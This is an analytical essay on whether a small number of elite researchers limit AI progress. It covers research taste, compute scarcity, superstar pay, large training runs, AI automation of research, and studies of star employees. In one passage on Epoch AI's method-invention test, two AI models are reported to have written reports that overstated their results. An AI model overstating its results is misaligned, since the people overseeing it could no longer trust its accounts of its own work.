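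Taste is therefore a different kind of input from headcount. A hundred extra programmers may have nothing to do if every chip is busy, but one person who stops the company from running useless experiments frees chips for better ones. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version includes this skill as a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn from a run a thousandth the size of the frontier what others learn only at full size, the company can run a thousand times as many informative experiments. The estimate of σ assumes that this factor never changed, so better researchers could make up for scarce chips even if the elasticity between people and experiments were zero.

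The forecasters' figure for how much taste varies comes from a survey with 12 respondents. The respondents put a top researcher, at roughly the 99.9th percentile, at about 3.7 times the median. The model assumes that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts someone at the 95th percentile at about twice the median. The survey answers are opinions about colleagues that nobody checked against experimental results, and a handful of different respondents could have changed the figure a lot. The respondents also had no agreed unit for taste. AI Futures says that only some of its model's parameters are based on empirical data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

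In an earlier survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster, according to Forethought. This does not contradict the 3.7 figure, because the question was about improving every skill of thousands of people at once. But these insiders expect quality to matter far more than headcount alone would suggest.

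In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured research taste instead of relying on opinion. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and assigned each of eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, to at least two of them. The experts described experiments to an AI system instead of writing code. The system ran the experiments on a single H100 chip and reported the results, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. By the paper's definition, someone who reaches a given score in 20 hours has twice the taste of someone who needs 40.

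This definition makes taste and compute interchangeable, so a taste of 3.7 is equivalent to 3.7 times the compute for experiments. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year gains that much in about 11 months. That would be a large advantage from one person, but it applies only if that person chooses all of the company's experiments. Doubling taste also means reaching the same result in half the hours on the same chip, which is not the same as reaching it in the same hours with half the chips.

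The tasks also gave quick feedback and fitted on one chip, which are the conditions where skill can most easily replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn judged AI models against the best expert attempt at each problem, and the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). So, at least in small experiments, the skill is not confined to a few hundred people.

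Employers have a harder problem than benchmark designers because they have to recognise taste before the experiments have run. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then checked how often those who had judged the same proposals preferred the same ones. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68 per cent among the judgements in which they reported strong confidence.

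These ten people had between six months and four years of experience in safety research, so they were not the stars companies compete for. Taste may also be real even though they disagreed. If one of the ten had far better judgement than the rest, that person would often have disagreed with the others, and the study had no experimental results to show who was right. But employers also have trouble telling which candidates have better judgement, so they probably end up paying for a record of past successes, which reflects luck and access to compute as well as taste.

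### Why a large pay gap can come from a small difference in ability

Pay may be a better guide to ability, because companies stand to lose money if they misjudge it. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year. That is over ten times what most of their colleagues at frontier companies earn, and hundreds of times the roughly $50,000 a postdoctoral researcher earns. If pay were proportional to ability, the best-paid researchers would be over ten times as able as most of their colleagues.

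The economist Sherwin Rosen used what he called the superstar effect to explain why pay need not be proportional to talent. The effect arises when one person's work can serve a very large market and more work of slightly lower quality is a poor substitute. A singer meets both conditions, because a recording can reach any number of listeners and two mediocre concerts do not replace a good one. A plumber, who can serve only one house at a time, does not meet the first. Epoch AI notes that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

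AI researchers meet the first condition because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a single improvement reaches all of them. For the second condition, Epoch AI imagines a laboratory with enough compute to run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers would hardly help, because they would find the same two insights.

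Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to the laboratory and very good researchers cost $1 million a year. If the laboratory runs one such set of experiments a year, it gains by hiring the star for up to about $51 million. At that salary, the star would earn about 50 times as much as a colleague while producing only one and a half times as many insights. If the star left, the laboratory would lose a third of its insights, which is a serious loss but much smaller than one would expect from the difference in pay.

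The example depends on the very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If two of them each found two of the ten at random, they would together find 3.6 on average and beat the star at a fraction of the price. A laboratory could then make up for a shortage of stars by hiring people who think differently from one another. But this fails if the star's advantage lies in choosing which ten experiments to run, because extra researchers bring no extra compute and would have to share the same ten experiments. Scarce compute therefore makes good judgement more valuable and limits how far hiring more researchers can replace it.

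Pay also reflects other things, including the expensive lessons that researchers bring from former employers. Epoch AI adds that many top researchers also manage teams. Companies competing for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning, and they may overestimate how much quality matters. High pay is therefore good evidence that companies think quantity can't replace quality, but weak evidence of how large the difference in quality is.

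### What five researchers expected from abundant labour

People who have run frontier experiments may have a better sense of what limits those experiments than an economist working from price data. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how five current or former researchers at leading AI companies responded to a hypothetical case in interviews in March 2024. Each employee at their company would have 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would grow 900-fold, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

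Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. Overall, they expected progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three years, while the most cautious expected three years of progress in two. That lowest estimate is a 1.5-fold speed-up, which is below the range in the published summary.

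These guesses are hard to reconcile with the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, with equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times the labour would multiply research input by about 300. If progress is proportional to research input, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times corresponds to elasticities between about 0.5 and 0.93. The guesses would fit a higher elasticity if copies working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The interviewees were also judging AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from larger training runs that extra labour would not speed up.

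Their answers about experimental design bear more directly on taste, and they varied widely. Two of the five said that unlimited planning time would make experiments go at most 15 per cent faster, and two others said it would make them go at least twice as fast. One interviewee thought that many people were already excellent at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limited how good anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case somebody who could pick them out would be worth a great deal.

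They also expected this to vary by kind of work. Coding time limits small experiments more than compute does, and one interviewee thought fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular purposes, was limited more by talent than by chips. If so, a company short of compute could more easily compete through its people in post-training than in pretraining. Forethought warns that the interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional contacts, and that people found this way probably expect faster progress than the field as a whole.

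### The dispute over SlowCorp

A 2025 essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, examines the same problem by imagining a company with much less labour than usual. It compares three companies that each use a total of 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
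| Quality | Median of a frontier company | Mixed, as at a frontier company that expanded quickly | All equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents one whose AI systems do all the research. The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all SlowCorp achieved in its week. The author argues that if losing so much labour slows a company tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed one up by a similar factor, with a best guess of twentyfold. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at exactly the point where more labour stops helping.

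The worked example earlier in this section suggests one explanation. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that loses nine-tenths of its researchers keeps 18 per cent of its research input, while one with ten times as many researchers gets 1.8 times the input. The essay makes the same point with a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. The essay expresses doubt that AI research works like this, because the compute used in research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without becoming useless for lack of people.

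One reader of *Slow corporations* replied that the growth in total compute was irrelevant, since the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown with it. The reader asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which might have been too weak to show any benefit. The author answered that a company could build a smaller model than it could afford and run many experiments close to that size. It might use a thousandth of the training compute and make up the difference with better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same question, and neither thought experiments nor 27 data points can resolve it.

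SlowCorp is also a poor test of how much the best researchers matter, because it has less time, fewer staff and weaker researchers all at once. A better test would keep NormalCorp's chips, headcount and year of working time the same, and replace only its best researchers with median ones. The essay supposes that NormalCorp employs perhaps a fifth of the world's 1,000 best researchers, or 200 of its 4,000 people.

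The survey figure of 3.7 allows a rough estimate of how much a company would lose if its best 200 researchers were replaced. If the company's taste is the average taste of all its researchers, as the AI Futures model assumes, it falls by about 6.5 per cent. If instead a few people at the very top choose the experiments for everybody, taste falls from 3.7 times the median to about 2.0 times, the level of the best person left, and the company gets only a little over half as much from each experiment. The loss could therefore be barely noticeable or crippling, depending on how many of the company's decisions those 200 people make.

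## Inventing methods, running large training runs, and what AI now automates

The best researchers can make more decisions for a whole company in some kinds of work than in others. Someone has to propose a new method, and someone has to judge whether a gain in small tests will last at full scale. A much larger group has to keep thousands of chips working while the final model trains. A company can have plenty of one of these skills and too little of another.

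### One idea from proposal to full run

Muon is a well-documented example because its developers worked in public. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Ordinary optimisers tend to change a large grid of parameters mostly in a few directions, while Muon evens out the change across all directions. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed it in 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Inventing it required very little money, but it did require someone who understood the mathematics of training.

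Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that in longer runs the parameters grew too large for the chips' low-precision arithmetic to handle accurately. The team fixed this by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step, and also scaled the changes to each grid of parameters according to its shape. It then trained models of increasing size with Muon and with AdamW, the standard optimiser, and found that Muon needed about half as much compute to reach the same performance.

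The next increase in size exposed another fault. Attention scores set how strongly a model relates one word to another. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model with a trillion parameters, describes a medium-sized test in which these scores quickly passed 1,000, high enough that training can collapse. The engineers added a rule that scales back the responsible parameters whenever a score passes a limit, and K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion word fragments without a sudden jump in its error. These later steps required people who could recognise early signs of trouble, specialists in numerical precision and in splitting calculations across chips, and managers willing to risk an expensive run on a new optimiser.

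Most ideas never get that far, partly because some only look good by chance. If a team tests 100 useless changes and results vary randomly by about 1 per cent from run to run, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 per cent better than the unchanged model. Other changes do help small models, but only with something that larger models learn anyway. Some reduce the amount of arithmetic but leave chips idle while data moves between them.

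A gain that fades slowly is harder to catch. Researchers usually test a promising change on a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate the trend to the size they want. Suppose a change lowers the error above the floor by 5 per cent in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, but that error then falls in proportion to compute^(−0.045) instead of compute^(−0.050). After a hundredfold increase in compute, the advantage is still 2.8 per cent, and random variation of 1 per cent between runs could easily hide the decline. The advantage disappears at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 3.8 × 10²⁵, the size of the largest run for Meta's Llama 3, the change makes the error about 2.5 per cent worse.

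More model sizes would help, but they require a lot of computing time. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists a ladder of models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters that takes 18,432 H100-hours. That is about 460 times the chip time that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed in their test of research taste, and even the largest model on the ladder is tiny by frontier standards.

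Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that many researchers have long lists of ideas to try. The hard part, he said, is choosing among them with very incomplete information, because nobody can test every idea at the size of the final model. He also guessed that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. With unlimited compute, a company could test all the ideas and would hardly need anyone to choose.

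### Keeping thousands of chips working

Once a company commits to a full run, it depends on different people. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected stops over 54 days, or about one every three hours, in the pretraining of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 per cent of these stops. The chips work in step, so one faulty chip can halt the rest, and the engineers or their software must then restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta still kept the chips training for more than 90 per cent of the time.

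These figures amount to one stop per 5.8 years of operation for a single chip, so people can't learn this work on small machines. At that rate, a university group with eight chips would see a stop about every nine months, while a company with 100,000 chips would see one every half hour.

Meta relied much more on people to keep the run going when it trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, in late 2021. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the run needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 chips, and the team also published its logbook. Besides handling hardware problems, the engineers sometimes had to step in when the model's error began to climb. They went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step. They also switched to a simpler optimiser mid-run, saw no benefit and switched back.

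By 2024, Meta had automated much of this work. Llama 3's training needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, on more than 16 times as many chips. The two reports' counts differ slightly in what they cover, since a manual restart can be minor. But Meta clearly needed less human attention per chip, even before AI agents could do such work.

The OPT paper has 19 authors, the Llama 3 report more than 500 and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) more than 3,000. Companies set their own rules for who counts as a contributor, so these lists are a poor guide to how many people a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is more useful because it lists people's roles, including 18 core contributors to pretraining. Judging by their titles, seven led work on optimisation, model design or data, and the other 11 worked on areas such as supercomputing, networking, speed,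 uptime and checking that the hardware and software gave correct results. A separate entry credits people with "training run babysitting".

### Why so few people have led a large run

A training recipe is partly a list of settings that anyone could copy, and companies evidently consider the written part valuable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a study that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted inside the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the knowledge doesn't exist only in people's heads.

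Other parts are harder to pass on. A reader of the OPT logbook can learn that lowering the learning rate rescued the run, but not how to distinguish a harmless jump in the error from the start of a collapse. Engineers learn that by watching many runs. AI models have become very good at repeating research that is fully written down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the results in CORE-Bench, a set of published studies, to nearly all of them in 15 months. But CORE-Bench supplies each study's code and data, which outsiders don't have for a frontier run.

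Few people have experience with large training runs, mainly because few organisations can pay for them. Meta reports that its 405-billion-parameter model took about 31 million chip-hours to train. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $62 million, not counting the experiments that preceded the run.

If a dozen companies can afford large training runs, and each has 18 leading posts in pretraining, as OpenAI had for GPT-4, about 216 people would hold these posts, however many others could do the work. Estimates of "a couple hundred" people may therefore reflect the number of jobs more than the number of people who could do them. Each run also gives experience to deputies and to the people who monitor it, so the pool of capable people should grow as companies train more models.

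### What AI now does inside the companies

The AI researchers Owen interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be automated before the search for ideas. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at several frontier companies. Anthropic said in a June 2026 paper that Claude writes 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported that the share exceeded 90% in September, and that the code each engineer contributes per day had increased 45-fold since 2024 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

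Neither figure shows how much faster research goes. If writing code used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and now takes none, the researcher can do at most 1.7 times as much work. Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

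In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarised more detailed figures that OpenAI published in November. Although OpenAI had reported success with some tasks lasting days, agents working alone completed only 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

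These results don't show a neat split between easy engineering and hard research. In 2021, experienced engineers watched training runs, and agents now do much of that work. Writing complex inference code is also engineering, but agents usually fail at it. Epoch AI has divided a frontier company's research workflow into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Separate ratings fit this uneven pattern better than a single figure for the whole job.

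A small experiment suggests how quickly AI help with engineering has improved. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had a single task with an obvious measure of success, so it shows little about choosing what to work on. The speed-up is relative to Opus 4.6, so it comes on top of whatever help that model already gave.

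### Whether whole companies have become faster

METR looked for the same effect in Anthropic's overall progress. Over 11 weeks, METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

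Research compute might explain a good part of it, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. One version of the argument uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Labour alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, and compute alone 1.37 times. On this reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and there is no good evidence for or against that assumption. Douglas guesses that ten times the compute would give a fivefold gain, which would raise compute's weight in the formula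 to about 0.7.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment in the organisation.

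Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His claim and the October report could both be true, because if improvements become harder to find each year, AI may be doing much of the work and only keeping progress steady. But the report deserves more weight because it included measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about his own company's success. Automated coding has not yet clearly made every frontier company faster.

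### Whether AI can choose what to work on

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent methods. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short.

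The test sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many researchers try for such a result and fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have got 15 per cent. The result therefore shows that these models couldn't reproduce a good invention on demand, but not whether they were worse than most of the people frontier companies employ.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a less specific target. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers. Two cases are a very small sample, and graders who have answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly. Still, METR (2026) noticed a similar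 weakness when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but in open-ended research it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

The weakness also appears outside machine learning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

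Where feedback is quick, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, AI is already much better at choosing. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another case, in which an AI method called TTT-Discover made a piece of chip code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". Muon was a more original contribution to its field, but a frontier company also has plenty of work in which executing a known strategy better is very valuable.

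### How long direction could stay scarce

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI models complete half the time. For tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, about nine months later.

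AI may be further behind on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, models would reach month-long tasks about 18 months later, in early 2029. Naam finds that the gap has been growing, which would delay this further.

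AI progress at choosing research directions is harder to forecast, because the reinforcement learning that improved coding depends on answers that can be quickly marked right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it, so judgement is improving too, though from a lower starting point than coding.

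Forecasters have already underestimated progress once in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent that year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Todd extrapolated from six months of ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude may have taken over the easiest work first during that time. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A period of a few years in which engineering is plentiful but research direction is scarce therefore seems more likely than one lasting a few months or a decade, though the evidence is too thin to rule out either.

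During such a period, the people who choose the experiments could matter more than they do now. In one future described in Anthropic's June paper, people still set the direction while AI does most of the development, so a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000. Agents can write code for every idea on Douglas's list, but the company still has to decide which ideas to run on its chips. A rival without experienced engineers would also benefit, because agents could do much of the work that once required people who had already kept a large training run going.

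## What research on star employees says about moving between employers

Whether a company's best researcher does as well after moving to a rival depends on what made the researcher successful. Individual skill, such as research taste, moves with the person. Team capital, the habits and shared knowledge that people build by working together, is of little use with anyone else, so it moves only if the team does. The researcher may also know the former employer's methods, including unpublished parts of its training recipe. Economists have studied these factors mostly in other professions, where individual performance is easier to observe.

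### Analysts who changed banks

The best-known evidence comes from *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), which followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the top four for their industry, a rank that fewer than 5 per cent achieved in 1996. Most analysts who changed banks stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients, so little changed apart from their employer.

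Star analysts' performance fell by about 20 per cent on average after a move and had not recovered five years later, though only 46 per cent of them did poorly in their first year. *Can They Take It With Them?*, by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, found that the fall was largest for analysts who went to a bank with weaker capabilities and for those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equal banks did worse for two years. Those who moved to a better bank or took colleagues with them had no significant decline, but moving to a better bank did not improve their performance either.

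*Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* reports that stars' performance dipped only briefly when a bank hired them to strengthen an existing business, but stayed down longer when it hired them to start something new. Stars who brought a group of colleagues with them declined less.

Part of the 20 per cent decline may have little to do with the quality of the analysts' work. The rankings came from votes by money managers, who judged forecasts but also responsiveness and service, which a bank with a strong sales force can help an analyst improve. The analysts also chose when to move, and if they tended to leave at the peak of their reputation, some decline would have followed anyway. Analysts who can persuade a whole team to move with them may also be better than those who can't.

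In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt, so the inventors did not choose when to leave. Those who had depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents, while teammates who moved to a new employer together became more productive. The inventors still chose whom to move with, but the result agrees with the analyst research that part of a star's performance depends on the team.

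Hiring a star also affects the people already at the new employer. A study described by the business school IESE found that other analysts at a bank did worse after a star arrived, because they lost more in resources to the newcomer than they gained in know-how. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found the opposite in 255 evolutionary biology departments between 1980 and 2008. According to Business Insider's *Here's Why Hiring A Star Performer Lifts Up An Entire Organization*, a department's output rose by 54 per cent on average after a star joined, largely because the star attracted other strong researchers. Departments that were already improving may have found it easier to hire stars, so the 54 per cent figure may overstate the star's effect. An AI company might see both effects, since a famous hire attracts applicants but also needs chips that colleagues were using.

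### What colleagues lose

Economists have estimated how much stars contribute to their colleagues' work by studying losses that nobody chose, such as sudden deaths. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these scientists' coauthors, about 47 for each, with similar coauthors of stars who had lived. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Across 47 coauthors, that is equivalent to losing the output of two to four people, in addition to the star's own research.

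Coauthors who worked on topics closely related to the star's lost the most, but those who had collaborated with the star often or recently did not lose significantly more than the rest. The star's connections at the main funding agency also made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace.

Among ordinary inventors, close collaboration mattered much more. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It compared their 14,150 surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patent count, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower.

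Most of the decline came from joint work that could no longer happen. On average after the death, survivors produced about 9 per cent fewer patents in total, but only about 3 per cent fewer patents that did not involve the deceased. The decline was larger when the two had worked together longer, so partnerships seem to become more valuable over time.

Inventors at the same employer who had never patented with the deceased lost nothing, and their own patenting rose slightly. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that a death may have opened up promotions and resources for them. This result is evidence against the replacement reading, at least for ordinary inventors, because employers seem to have had other people who could step in. But the effect on co-inventors was much larger when the deceased was among the top 2 per cent of inventors by citations, the kind of person the scarcity claim is about.

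Stars also train others. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors, whom it considered Jewish or politically unreliable. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to estimate how much the quality of professors affected their doctoral students. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. The students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals, according to Inside Higher Ed.

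Established professors were affected much less by whom their university lost. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of their local department had no effect on their productivity, but the quality of their coauthors had a strong effect. Jaravel and colleagues cite figures from this research showing that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. If AI companies are similar, a departure outside their own projects would hardly affect the productivity of most experienced staff. The harm to junior staff could last longer, because a company that loses its best researchers also loses the people who would have trained their replacements.

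### Who fills the gap

A star's death can also open a field to new people. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in those subfields than they otherwise would have, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had previously written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the non-collaborators' gain was larger in absolute terms. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

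That total leaves out the star's own papers, so it doesn't show that a subfield was better off without its star. Some collaborators may also have moved to other topics instead of publishing less. But the outsiders, who mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had kept outsiders away through control of funding or journals, and the prospect of challenging a leader seems to have been enough to deter them.

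If AI research worked like the fields Azoulay and colleagues studied, losing some of its leading people might change its direction more than its speed, which would count against the claim that they determine its pace. However, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where equipment is so expensive that a handful of large teams do all the work, and frontier AI is close to that description. A biologist can enter a neighbouring subfield with an existing laboratory and a new grant, but someone with a different idea about pretraining may need tens of millions of dollars of computing to test it at full scale.

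### Knowledge of the former employer's methods

None of this research measures what a star tells a new employer about the old one. The studies of scientists' deaths can't measure it, because no new employer gains the scientist's knowledge. The analyst rankings track the analyst's own performance, so they would miss a case in which the analyst did worse but the new bank learned something valuable.

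*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) measures the productivity of companies that hire AI staff from other companies. The gains were two to three times as large as those from other information-technology hires, after accounting for the amount of labour. They were also larger when the staff came from companies with few layers of management and lean operations. This suggests people bring something from their former workplace as well as their own ability, though such companies may also attract better people. The study covers AI staff in general, so it can't show how much a frontier company's methods are worth to a rival.

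| Evidence | Individual skill | Team capital | Former employer's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who changed banks | Yes, mixed with other things that move | Partly, by comparing solo and group moves | No |
| Deaths of eminent scientists | Partly, as ideas that coauthors lose | Partly, but close collaboration made little difference | No |
| Dismissals in Germany | Partly, through the effect on students | Partly, through lost coauthors | No |
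| Deaths of inventors | Little | Yes, through lost joint work | No |
| Companies hiring AI staff | Mixed with methods | No | Partly, by comparing former employers |

### How AI laboratories differ from banks

Groysberg and Nanda (2004) argued that Wall Street analysts are among the professionals most likely to keep up their performance when they change employers, so people in other jobs should find it harder. An AI researcher who changes companies leaves behind proprietary code, years of unpublished experimental results, colleagues and a particular supply of chips. On this reasoning, researchers' performance should fall more than analysts' did, and fall most after a move to a company with less compute. Moving as a group should help, which gives some support to Meta's decision to hire several researchers from the same rivals in 2025.

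A researcher's knowledge of methods could be worth more to a new employer than the performance lost in moving. If a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year and is 20 per cent less valuable for two years after a move, the new employer loses $4 million. A 30 million yuan experiment, within the range 36Kr reported, costs a little over $4 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. If the researcher remembers one such experiment that failed at the old company, and the new employer was about to try it, avoiding it would make up for the lost performance.

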